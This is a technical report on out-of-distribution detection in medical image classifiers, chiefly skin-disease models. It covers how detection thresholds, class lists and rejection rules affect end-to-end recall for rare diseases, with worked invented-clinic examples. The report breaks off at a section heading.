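# Out-of-distribution detection and the recall of rare inputs in deployed classifiers

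## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a deployed classifier

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how closely an input resembles a classifier's training data. The classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, and the detector is meant to stop it from labelling inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a program that sorts photographs of skin into 26 diseases will eventually receive a photograph of a different disease, or one that doesn't show skin at all.

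In this report, a known class is a category that the classifier has training examples for and is meant to handle in use. An outlier is an input that belongs to no known class or is not a valid input for the system. A rare class is a known class with few training examples and few cases in use. Detectors can confuse rare classes with outliers because both look unlike most of the training data. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026), a paper on detection in medical images, describes models that mistake rare diseases for outliers and outliers for rare diseases.

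### Why a classifier names something for every image

Most image classifiers end in the same calculation. For each class *c* on its list the network computes a raw number *z*, and a function called softmax turns the raw numbers into shares that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has three entries (melanoma, mole, benign keratosis) and a photograph produces the raw numbers 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives melanoma a share of 79% and the other two about 11% each. Now suppose a photograph of a carpet, which matches nothing on the list, produces −8, −10 and −10. Melanoma gets 79% again, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. The formula reserves no share for "none of these". The 79% means that melanoma is the best candidate if the picture shows one of the three conditions, but the calculation doesn't check whether it does.

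*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how software for retinal images can receive chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye by mistake and still produce disease probabilities for them. A 2019 competition for skin-cancer classifiers included test images from categories absent from the training data. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant, as Combalia and colleagues (2022) report in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*.

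Low confidence is also an ambiguous signal. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, that a model can be uncertain because an image lies outside its training data or because two known diseases look alike. In the second case, the image is valid and its correct label is among the classifier's labels.

In dermatology, there is too little data to fix these problems by adding more classes to the classifier. Public skin datasets cover a handful of lesion types, while Li, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, put the number of clinically identified diseases at a few thousand. Some of these are so rare that training on every class is impossible, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021).

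### One image from upload to action

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google research system that is a useful example, although it is not a deployed product. The study used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs that medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases, were the known classes, and the other 199 conditions in the data served as outliers. In the larger collection behind the study, the 26 known conditions account for roughly 80% of cases.

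Say a medical assistant uploads three photographs of a rash. The network converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describe its visual features, then averages the three lists into one for the case. Its last layer uses softmax to assign a probability to each of 94 categories. Twenty-six are the known classes, and the other 68 are rare conditions that the researchers added to the training data as examples of conditions outside the known classes. The system never reports these 68 as diagnoses. The sum of their probabilities is the probability that the case is an outlier, and the case's score is one minus that sum. A higher score means that the case looks more like the known classes.

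If the 68 shares add up to 0.35, the score is 0.65. The system flags an input as an outlier if its score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the rash passes, and the system reports whichever of the 26 known classes has the largest share, perhaps eczema. It would flag a case with a score of 0.4 and abstain. The 68 training conditions only stand in for everything else off the list, and the researchers tested the system on 65 other conditions that were not in its training data.

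Here a single network produces both the class prediction and the detection score. Other designs compute the score from an already trained classifier or train a separate model to produce it. All these designs compute a score, compare it with a threshold, and then act on the result.

Developers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of known-class inputs pass, a convention Hong and colleagues describe. To find this value, a developer takes a calibration set of labelled images not used in training and ranks them by score. With 1,000 such images, the threshold goes just above the scores of the lowest 50. The procedure takes no account of which diseases those 50 images show, and a later section discusses the consequences for rare classes.

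A flag by itself does nothing for anyone. The system still needs a rule for what follows, and there are four obvious candidates:

- It can refuse the input and ask for another one.
- It can accept the image but hide the classifier's output.
- It can send the case to a person, as Guha Roy and colleagues propose when they have the model defer to a clinician.
- It can show the classifier's label together with a warning that the image looks unfamiliar.

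A system may combine these, for instance by hiding the label and putting the case in a dermatologist's queue. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat the response to an alert as part of the design. They say developers should decide before deployment what immediate action to take, how to assess the alert, and how to correct its cause.

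### Four kinds of unusual image

The score is a single number, so it doesn't show why an image was flagged. The software that receives it handles two images with a score of 0.4 the same way, even if one shows a treatable disease from the list and the other shows a carpet. At least four different situations can produce a low score, and they call for different actions.

The first is a rare known class. The dataset of the 2019 skin competition, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses. Two of them, dermatofibroma (a harmless nodule) and vascular lesions, have fewer than 300 images each, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. A new photograph of a dermatofibroma may well look odd next to a training set in which more than half the images show ordinary moles. The detector should still pass it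 to the classifier without flagging it, because dermatofibroma is one of the diagnoses the developers promised to handle.

When an image shows a disease that the training data never contained, no label on the list can be right, so the system should withhold its diagnosis and pass the case to a clinician. It should not reject the image as unusable, because the photograph is good and the patient does have a disease. Hong and colleagues add that a physician can label such cases and developers can later train the classifier on them. The ISIC 2019 test set has 8,238 images, including 2,047 of this kind under the heading "unknown". *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* drops all 2,047 and tests on the remaining 6,191, which measures how well a system chooses among eight diagnoses but not how it handles diseases outside those eight.

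A known disease in a photograph from an unfamiliar device is harder to settle. Varshney (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, treats unknown diseases and changes of hardware or clinical setting as separate detection problems. With a new camera, the correct label is still one of the classifier's options, and the classifier may well choose it. Hong and colleagues argue that a model ought to tolerate slight changes of this sort instead of rejecting them. The detector should let the image through if tests show that the classifier is accurate on images from that device. If tests show otherwise, or if nobody has run them, the clinic should take a new photograph with a supported camera or ask a person to look.

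Invalid input is the easy case. If someone submits a chest X-ray or a photo of the carpet to a skin classifier, no skin diagnosis is correct, so the system should refuse the image and ask for the right one. Sending it to a dermatologist would waste their time.

Rare and foreign inputs also get mixed up outside medicine. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign and a rare European sign, present in only a few training images, are both unfamiliar to the model. The car still has to read the European sign, even if the model has failed to learn it, because the car was designed for conditions that include that sign but not the Chinese one.

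Researchers more often sort outliers by their distance from valid inputs. Near outliers resemble valid inputs, such as a skin disease the classifier was not trained on, and far outliers plainly do not, such as a holiday photograph. Papers draw the boundary differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near outliers as classes from the same dataset that the model was not trained on, and far outliers as images from a different type of imaging. Anudeep and Sundaresan count a side view of the chest as a near outlier for a classifier of frontal chest X-rays, even if it shows no new disease. Guha Roy and colleagues count both poor-quality photographs and pictures that do not show skin as far outliers. A rare class that the classifier was trained on is neither a near nor a far outlier.

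### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 1,000 images from known classes and 250 outliers, about the same four-to-one mix as in the Google data. The detector's threshold lets 95% of the known-class images through. Twenty of the 1,000 show a dermatofibroma. Of those, 12 pass the detector, and the classifier names 9 of the 12 correctly.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented clinic |
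|---|---|---|
| Retention | Share of known-class images that the detector lets through, overall or for one class | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |
| Wrongful rejection | A known-class image that the detector flags as an outlier | 50 images |
| Missed outlier | An outlier that the detector lets through to the classifier | 150 images |
| False alarm | A finding from the whole system on an image that does not have it | 90 reports of cancer: 60 on missed outliers, 30 on harmless known lesions |
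| End-to-end recall | Share of a class's cases that pass the detector and also get the right name | 9 of 20 dermatofibromas, or 45% |
| FPR95 | Share of outliers let through when the threshold keeps 95% of all known-class images; lower is better | 150 of 250, or 60% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outlier; 50% is chance | 80%, or 80 of every 100 random pairs |

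A patient with a dermatofibroma would care about end-to-end recall, which is easy to overlook. Someone who evaluates the classifier only on the images that reach it will count 9 correct out of 12 and report 75% recall. Including the eight dermatofibroma images that the detector rejected lowers recall to 9 out of 20, or 45%. These rejections also have little effect on overall retention, which is 95%, while retention for dermatofibroma is 60%.

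AUROC is a popular single-number summary of a detector because it needs no threshold. It reaches 100% when every known-class image scores above every outlier, and *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that result for telling standard retinal photographs from other pictures. Guha Roy and colleagues report 83% for their final system on skin conditions it had not been taught. The tasks differ, so these figures do not rank the methods. AUROC can also hide poor performance on a rare class, because it averages over all known-class images. In the invented clinic, the 20 dermatofibromas are 2% of those images, so even if all 20 scored below every outlier, AUROC would fall by at most two percentage points.

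Papers also differ on whether "positive" means an outlier or a known-class input, which can reverse the meaning of a result. Hong and colleagues label outliers as positive, so a "false positive" is a wrongful rejection. Guha Roy and colleagues report one measure, the area under the inlier precision-recall curve, that treats known-class inputs as positive, so a "false positive" there is a missed outlier. FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", so its meaning also depends on the convention. With known-class inputs as positive, it has the meaning given in the table. With outliers as positive, it is, read literally, the share of *known-class* images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers, which involves a different threshold and usually gives a different number. The direction of the score varies too, and the detector that Hong and colleagues define flags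 inputs *above* the threshold. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

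## Deciding whether a rare disease counts as known or unknown

Whether a skin disease counts as known depends on the developers' class list. Dermatofibroma is a known class in the ISIC 2019 competition but an outlier in the Google dermatology study. Actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, is one of Google's 26 known classes but the unknown disease for BinaryHeads, another skin classifier. Rejecting the same image can therefore be an error under one list and correct under another.

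A developer with thirty images of a rare disease can give it its own class, merge it into a broader class, or leave it off the list of classes.

The system can name the disease only if the disease has its own class, but thirty images are too few to train and test that class well. If the developer uses 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, the test set has three images, so measured recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Guha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Weng and colleagues, which found that class balancing and few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) did little for rare skin conditions. The system may name a patient's disease correctly, give it the wrong name or wrongly reject the image as unknown, and the developer has little basis for predicting which.

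Merging diseases into a broad class gives the patient a vaguer answer, which is fine if everyone in that class needs the same next step. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, applied roughly this test when choosing labels for an earlier Google classifier. They wanted a clinician without dermatology training to know from each label what to do next. "Alopecia" (hair loss) was too broad because two common kinds need different treatment. Merging eczema with tinea, a fungal infection, would fail the test badly because the steroid creams that help eczema can make tinea worse.

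If the developer leaves the disease off the list, the patient depends on the detector. The best outcome is that it flags the image and a clinician sees the patient. The worst is that it misses the image and the classifier misdiagnoses the patient with a common disease.

Dropping a difficult class also makes the detector's figures look better. In the previous section's invented clinic, the detector rejected 8 of 20 dermatofibromas. If dermatofibroma is taken off the list of known classes, those eight rejections count as correct, and overall retention rises from 95% to 95.7% (938 of 980) although no score has changed. The 12 dermatofibromas that pass now count as missed outliers, but someone who reads only the retention figure won't see them.

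### A cutoff of 100 cases

Liu and colleagues started with 421 skin conditions and kept the 26 most common, so that each would have at least 100 cases for development and a projected 25 for validation. They put the other 395 into a category named "Other", which made up 22% of the 3,756 validation cases. Eczema, the largest single condition, made up 17.5%. Roy and Ren (2022) refer to this result in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* when they say that hundreds of rare conditions made up around 20% of cases. A clinic with that mix of patients would see one of these conditions in about one case in five.

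A cutoff like this measures how much data the developers have, which isn't quite the same as how rare a disease is. Guha Roy and colleagues kept the 100-case rule, and their outlier list includes rosacea, scabies and shingles, which few doctors would call rare. It also includes angiosarcoma, a rare and aggressive cancer.

A classifier can also perform poorly on diseases that are on its list. The 2019 classifier's first choice was correct in 71% of validation cases, but its average recall was only 60% when each of the 26 conditions counted equally. The gap suggests that it did worse on the smaller classes.

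Other developers base the list on the task. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, built a classifier for stages of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, from cross-sectional scans of the retina. Their outliers were two fairly common conditions, diabetic macular edema and retinal vein occlusion, and one rare inherited condition, Stargardt disease. With eight training examples of each outlier class, they reached an AUROC of 93.7% on these near outliers. But only 19 of the 295 near-outlier test images showed Stargardt disease, so the figure is weak evidence of performance on the rare condition.

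### Training on rare diseases without reporting them

In 2021, Guha Roy and colleagues used conditions too rare to support classes of their own in hierarchical outlier detection, the method behind the 68 extra categories in the previous section's rash example. It remains a clear example of deliberately treating rare disease as unknown.

The researchers divided the outlier conditions themselves among training, validation and test sets, so that no condition appeared in two sets:

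| | Known classes | Known-class cases | Outlier conditions | Outlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

They also kept each patient in a single set and balanced the sets for skin type and for how dangerous the outlier conditions are if untreated. The 68 training conditions average 16 cases each, and some have only one or two.

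Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the correct answer. Here the loss has two parts. For a case *x* with the correct label *y*,

$$L = -\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda \log \sum_{c \in G(y)} p(c\mid x)$$

where *G(y)* is the group that contains *y*: either the 26 known classes or the 68 outlier conditions. The first, fine-grained term depends on the probability of the exact condition. The coarse term depends only on the probability of the correct group, and λ sets its weight.

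Suppose the network sees a training case of lichen planus, an inflammatory disease in the outlier group, and assigns a probability of 0.30 to lichen planus, 0.40 in total to the other 67 outlier conditions, and 0.30 to the known classes. The fine-grained term is −log 0.30, or 1.20, and the coarse term before weighting is −log 0.70, or 0.36. If the network moves 0.10 from the known classes to other outlier conditions, the fine-grained term stays at 1.20 and the coarse term drops to 0.22. The loss falls although the network is no better at recognising lichen planus. This matters for a disease such as rosacea, which appeared only in the test set. No single category fits it, but the network may assign some probability to each of several outlier categories, and the detector uses their sum.

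The researchers compared the method with simpler ones on the same network, which they had pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on the 26 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share as the score, no outliers in training | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure, same score | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One shared category for all training outliers | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
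| 68 separate outlier categories, no coarse term | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 categories with the coarse term, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Final ensemble of five models | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Most of the AUROC gain over the shared category came from giving each rare condition its own label. The coarse term added about one point of AUROC and improved FPR95 more, but slightly reduced accuracy. Its weight had to be chosen carefully, because accuracy on the known classes fell to 50.5% with λ = 1. The researchers think that weighting the coarse term this heavily amounts to training the network only to separate known classes from outliers.

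Training on a larger number of rare diseases also raised AUROC, from 73.1% with 17 outlier conditions to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. AUROC had not leveled off, so a hospital with a larger archive of rare cases might do better.

The final ensemble was best at flagging the most dangerous outliers. Its AUROC was 89.2% for conditions that can kill or permanently impair if untreated, compared with 83.3% for low-risk conditions. This is encouraging, but the high-risk group had only 64 cases. The FPR95 is also high. With known classes as positive, about six in ten outliers would still reach the classifier at a threshold that accepts 95% of known cases.

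### What the Google cost analysis assumes

Guha Roy and colleagues compared kinds of error by giving each a penalty. Naming the wrong disease has a penalty of 1, whether or not the patient's real condition is one of the known classes. Abstaining on a known-class case has a penalty of 0.5, because the user can still seek advice. Correct labels and abstentions on outliers have no penalty. A dermatologist checked these values, which the researchers present as rough approximations.

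The costs imply a rule for individual cases. Let *q* be the probability that the patient has any of the known diseases, and *p* the probability that the patient has the particular disease that the classifier would name. Naming it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, while abstaining has an expected cost of 0.5*q*. The system should therefore name the disease only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If *q* is 0.8, the proposed diagnosis must be more than 60% likely.

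The ensemble had a lower total penalty than a simpler ensemble with one shared outlier category, whatever share of outliers the two had to catch. Its penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of outliers. That threshold depends on the test set, where 937 of 2,129 cases (44%) were outliers. In a clinic where outliers make up 20% of cases, abstentions on known classes would account for more of the total penalty, and the best threshold would probably flag fewer cases.

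The zero penalty for abstaining on an outlier is more debatable, because it treats a case of angiosarcoma as a complete success once the system declines to answer. Whether that's fair depends on how soon someone else makes the diagnosis, which is discussed later with the consequences of wrongful rejections. The matrix also gives all known diseases equal weight, so abstaining on a melanoma carries the same 0.5 penalty as abstaining on acne.

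### BinaryHeads keeps the small classes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues classified magnified images of the skin and kept dermatofibroma and vascular lesions as known classes, although each had fewer than 190 training images. Moles made up 59% of the 26,400 training images. They argue that ordinary detectors favour the most numerous disease when class sizes are this uneven, and their conference poster reports that a standard softmax detector wrongly flagged images from small classes more often than images from large ones.

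BinaryHeads has one shared image-processing network and seven small classifiers, or heads, one for each known disease. Each head answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows melanoma, and computes its own probability from a raw number *z*:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

Unlike softmax shares, these probabilities don't have to add up to one, so every head can give the same image a low probability. Softmax gave melanoma a 79% share for the carpet photograph from the previous section, which had raw numbers of −8, −10 and −10. A BinaryHeads network that produced the same numbers would give melanoma a probability of 0.03%.

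Each disease also has its own threshold. The system discards diseases whose probabilities fall below their thresholds and names the most probable one left. If none is left, it reports an outlier. To set the thresholds, the developers picked a disease at random, chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy on the validation set, and repeated the process until the values settled.

Balanced accuracy is the average recall across all categories, with outliers counted as one category. It suits this problem because only 24 of the 2,331 test images were dermatofibromas. A system that got all 24 wrong would lose about 1 percentage point of ordinary accuracy but up to 12.5 points of balanced accuracy, because dermatofibroma is one of eight categories.

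On the full test set, BinaryHeads reached 65.21% accuracy and 58.10% balanced accuracy. It had higher balanced accuracy than two established detectors, one based on softmax shares and the other on an "energy" score computed from the raw outputs, and its ordinary accuracy was competitive. When the test contained few outliers, the separate thresholds raised balanced accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. Developers could set these thresholds without any outlier examples and lose only 0.37 points of balanced accuracy.

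The evidence for the small classes is weaker than it looks from the totals. With no outliers in the test, separate thresholds added 0.68 points of balanced accuracy. Each dermatofibroma image changes that score by about 0.52 points, so one or two images could account for the whole gain. The only unknown disease in the experiment, actinic keratosis, had 867 images, more than three times as many as dermatofibroma. The experiment therefore tested the system on a fairly common disease that the developers withheld, which may be easier or harder to spot than a truly rare one.

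Neither study compares the two choices on the same patients. That would require training one system with a rare disease as a class and another with the same disease as an outlier, then counting how many patients got the right diagnosis with each, whether from the software or from a doctor.

### Rare subtypes inside a common label

Even a careful class list can hide rare cases, because one label may cover several kinds of disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 99.4%. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type. The model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38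 subtle ones.

More worryingly, the model was worse at detecting pneumothorax (air around a lung that can make it collapse) in untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images already had one. The model's AUROC was 94% on cases with a drain and 77% on cases without one. The overall figure of 87% did not show this difference.

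These are classifier errors, but a detector could lose a subtype in the same way. If it flagged all 38 subtle hip fractures and no other hip fractures, it would still retain 94% of the class. Measuring retention separately for each class wouldn't reveal this loss, although it would reveal the lost dermatofibromas in the invented clinic.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden subtypes. A doctor can define and label them in advance, which works only for subtypes the doctor thinks of. A doctor can also look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the missing drains were found, although a very rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to notice. The third way is to have software group images by the network's internal features and then look for groups with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in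 the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same technique did not meaningfully separate the subtypes.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a way to find hidden groups when hospital records lack the information that would define them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that grouping images by a network's internal features can fail because training teaches the network to ignore variations that don't help with its task, so the features may no longer contain the difference that causes the errors. It also notes that distance-based outlier detectors catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how an image was taken. A hidden group can therefore get wrong labels without being flagged.

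### Referral or a name

There are good reasons to send every rare disease to a specialist. A developer with a handful of images cannot show that the classifier recognises the disease, and a confident misdiagnosis may delay treatment. Referral also covers diseases that nobody thought to put on the list. But it works only if the detector flags the case, and at the 95% setting Google's best system would have missed most outliers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also send many patients with eczema and acne to dermatologists, who Liu and colleagues say are consistently in short supply, particularly in rural areas.

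Referring a patient without naming the disease also withholds information that a specialist could use. The two skin studies at the centre of this choice date from 2021, and newer systems have strengthened the case for naming. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents and tests it on 564 samples from eight rare skin-disease categories, including 110 of generalised pustular psoriasis. It scored higher than two general medical models and a specialised skin model. *SkinFlow* (2026) doesn't rely on a fixed list of diseases, and evaluates diagnosis on about 1,200 images covering roughly 200 diseases. Still, *Mind the Rarities* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks mostly cover common conditions, and offers a dataset of 6,354 rare cases. A test made up only of rare diseases also can't show how often a system would give a rare diagnosis to someone with eczema.

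A system can refer the patient and also pass on a short list of possible diagnoses. In the 2019 Google study, the classifier's top prediction was correct for only 57% of malignant growths, but the correct diagnosis was among its top three for 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that melanoma on such a list may prompt a biopsy even if it isn't ranked first. The hierarchical network computes a separate probability for each of its 68 rare conditions and then discards the names. After testing whether the names help, a developer could show the most probable ones, marked as unverified, to the dermatologist who receives the case. Later sections cover training methods that keep rare diseases as full classes.

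## How one threshold places its errors on rare classes

Even when a rare disease is a known class, its images have to pass the detector before the classifier can name it. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues note in *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) that many deployed vision systems still separate known inputs from outliers with a single score. The usual 95% setting limits the total number of wrongful rejections but not how many come from the same disease.

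### What 95% retention guarantees

Let $p_c$ be the share of known-class images that belong to class *c*, and $r_c$ the retention of that class. Overall retention *R* is the average of the class retentions, weighted by these shares:

$$R = \sum_c p_c\, r_c$$

Wrongful rejections from class *c* make up $p_c(1-r_c)$ of all known-class images. They can't exceed the total share of wrongful rejections, $1-R$, which gives a lower bound on the retention of the class:

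$$r_c \ge 1 - \frac{1-R}{p_c}$$

At 95% overall retention, the bound is $1 - 0.05/p_c$.

| Class's share of known-class images | Guaranteed retention at 95% overall | Guaranteed retention at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

A class with 5% of the images or fewer can therefore lose all of them while the detector meets its target. In the ISIC 2019 training data, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions together make up less than 2.4% of the images. If the images in use had the same mix, a detector could reject every image of both and use less than half of its 5% allowance. At most 19 classes can each have more than 5% of the images, so for at least seven of the 26 known classes in Google's dermatology study, meeting the target did not guarantee that any images would be accepted.

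The bound describes the worst case. A detector that scored every class alike would keep 95% of each, but real detectors tend to keep less of the rare classes. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the known images several detectors rejected came mostly from rare classes. A later section explains why.

Some researchers set the threshold from the outliers instead. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) uses a value that catches a large proportion of the test outliers, such as 95%. This method doesn't set the share of known-class images that the detector keeps, either overall or in each class, so a developer who uses it has to measure how many the detector rejects.

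### An invented clinic with 10,000 known-class images

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 images from known classes, 100 of which show a rare disease, and 200 outliers. The numbers are invented. The classifier correctly names 80% of the rare-disease images that reach it. The developer tries two thresholds:

| | 95% overall retention | 99% overall retention |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class images rejected | 500 | 100 |
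| Rare-disease images rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Rare-disease images let through | 40 | 80 |
| Rare-disease images let through and correctly named | 32 | 64 |
| Outliers caught | 80 | 40 |
| Outliers missed | 120 | 160 |
| Total images flagged | 580 | 140 |

At 95% retention, end-to-end recall for the rare disease is 32%. The other known classes are barely affected because the detector keeps 95.6% of their images.

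The 580 flagged images include 80 outliers, 60 cases of the rare disease and 440 images of more common known diseases, so about one flag in seven is correct. The rare disease makes up 10% of the flagged images but only 1% of the known-class images. If the clinic discards flagged images, it therefore loses a disproportionate share of its rare-disease cases.

Overall retention also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same detector and threshold, but the rare disease makes up 10% of its known-class images. If retention within each class stays the same, overall retention drops from the 95% that the developer measured on the original patients to 90%.

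### When a looser threshold is worth the extra outliers

Moving from 95% to 99% retention lets through 400 more known-class images and 40 more outliers. Let *s* be the average saving from letting a known-class image through instead of rejecting it, and *m* the extra cost of missing an outlier instead of catching it. The looser threshold is worth it if

$$400s > 40m$$

so a missed outlier must cost less than ten times the saving on a known-class image. For any share of outliers π among all inputs, the condition is

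$$(1-\pi)\,\Delta R\; s > \pi\,\Delta F\; m$$

where Δ*R* is the rise in overall retention and Δ*F* the rise in the share of outliers let through. Here they are 0.04 and 0.20. If the detector behaves the same way but the clinic receives more outliers, the looser threshold becomes harder to justify:

| Outliers per 10,000 known-class images | Extra missed outliers | Looser threshold pays if *m* is below |
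|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 10*s* |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2*s* |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.8*s* |

The saving *s* depends on how accurately the classifier names the 400 known-class images that the looser threshold recovers. The Google penalties from the previous section were 0.5 for rejecting a known disease and 1 for a wrong name, including any name given to an outlier. If the classifier is right about 80% of the recovered images, their expected penalty is 0.2 each instead of 0.5, which saves 0.3 per image, or 120 in total. The looser threshold then reduces the total penalty if the clinic receives fewer than 600 outliers per 10,000 known-class images. But the recovered images had low scores, so the classifier may well do worse on them than on others. If it names only half of them correctly, the saving is zero, and the looser threshold only adds penalties for missed outliers.

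A single value of *s* also treats all diseases alike. The 400 recovered images consist of 360 from common classes and 40 from the rare one, so with separate savings the condition becomes

$$360\,s_{\text{common}} + 40\,s_{\text{rare}} > 40m$$

Suppose wrongly rejecting a case of a common disease does almost no harm, because any doctor will recognise the disease. Then the benefit of recovering a rare case must exceed the harm of a missed outlier. With 2,500 outliers instead of 200, it must exceed 12.5 times that harm. The next section covers how such rejections harm patients.

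### Chow's rule

The standard rule for rejecting uncertain inputs predates neural-network detectors. Chow (1957) studied character-reading machines and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings so that an optimal system would minimise expected loss.

Say a correct answer costs $w_c$, a wrong answer $w_e$ and a rejection $w_r$. If the most probable class has probability *P*, naming it has an expected cost of $Pw_c + (1-P)w_e$. The system should reject the input when this is more than $w_r$, which happens when

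$$1-P > \frac{w_r-w_c}{w_e-w_c}$$

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) bases the threshold on this cost ratio. With costs of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should name a disease only if the probability of that disease is above 80%. A higher rejection cost lowers this cutoff. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow proved in 1970 that the error rate and the rejection rate each change in only one direction as the rejection cost rises.

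Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, but a network only estimates them. Small errors are often harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cutoff of 80%, estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. An error matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes thresholds tied to the classes, which a later section covers.

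Even with exact probabilities, a classifier can miss many cases of a rare disease. Suppose one disease accounts for 99% of cases and another for 1%, and the system uses the 80% cutoff from above. It names the rare disease only if the image is more than 396 times as typical of that disease as of the common one. If the diseases were equally frequent, a factor of 4 would be enough. The system rejects images with a factor between about 25 and 396, and labels those with a lower factor as the common disease. These decisions minimise the average loss when all errors are equally serious, partly by rejecting or mislabelling many rare cases.

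A developer who wants the rare disease to count for more has to change the objective. In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) study rejection when a few classes dominate the data. They find that traditional rejection methods can be far from optimal for balanced error, the counterpart of the previous section's balanced accuracy, and for error on the worst group. They also derive the best rejection rule for balanced error, and an estimate of that rule gave better trade-offs on image benchmarks.

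### One confidence threshold across unequal groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how rejecting a classifier's least confident predictions affects the groups on which it is less accurate. They used five datasets and defined each group by its correct label and an incidental feature. In a chest X-ray dataset, one group had fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device. These patients, like those with untreated pneumothorax in the previous section, may not yet have a diagnosis.

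Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifier rejected more inputs, but the worst group often gained much less. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On the chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a task of classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as rejections increased.

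Accuracy can fall in this way when the classifier makes errors with high confidence. Suppose it classifies 60 of the 100 images in a group correctly. If a stricter threshold removes 30 of the correct predictions but only 5 of the 40 wrong ones, 30 of the remaining 65 are correct. The group loses coverage, and its accuracy drops from 60% to 46%.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. These groups are not rare classes, and the inputs are not outliers, so the study is indirect evidence about outlier detectors. But it shows that a threshold can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for the patients who most need an accurate answer.

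### The optimal rule when some inputs are outliers

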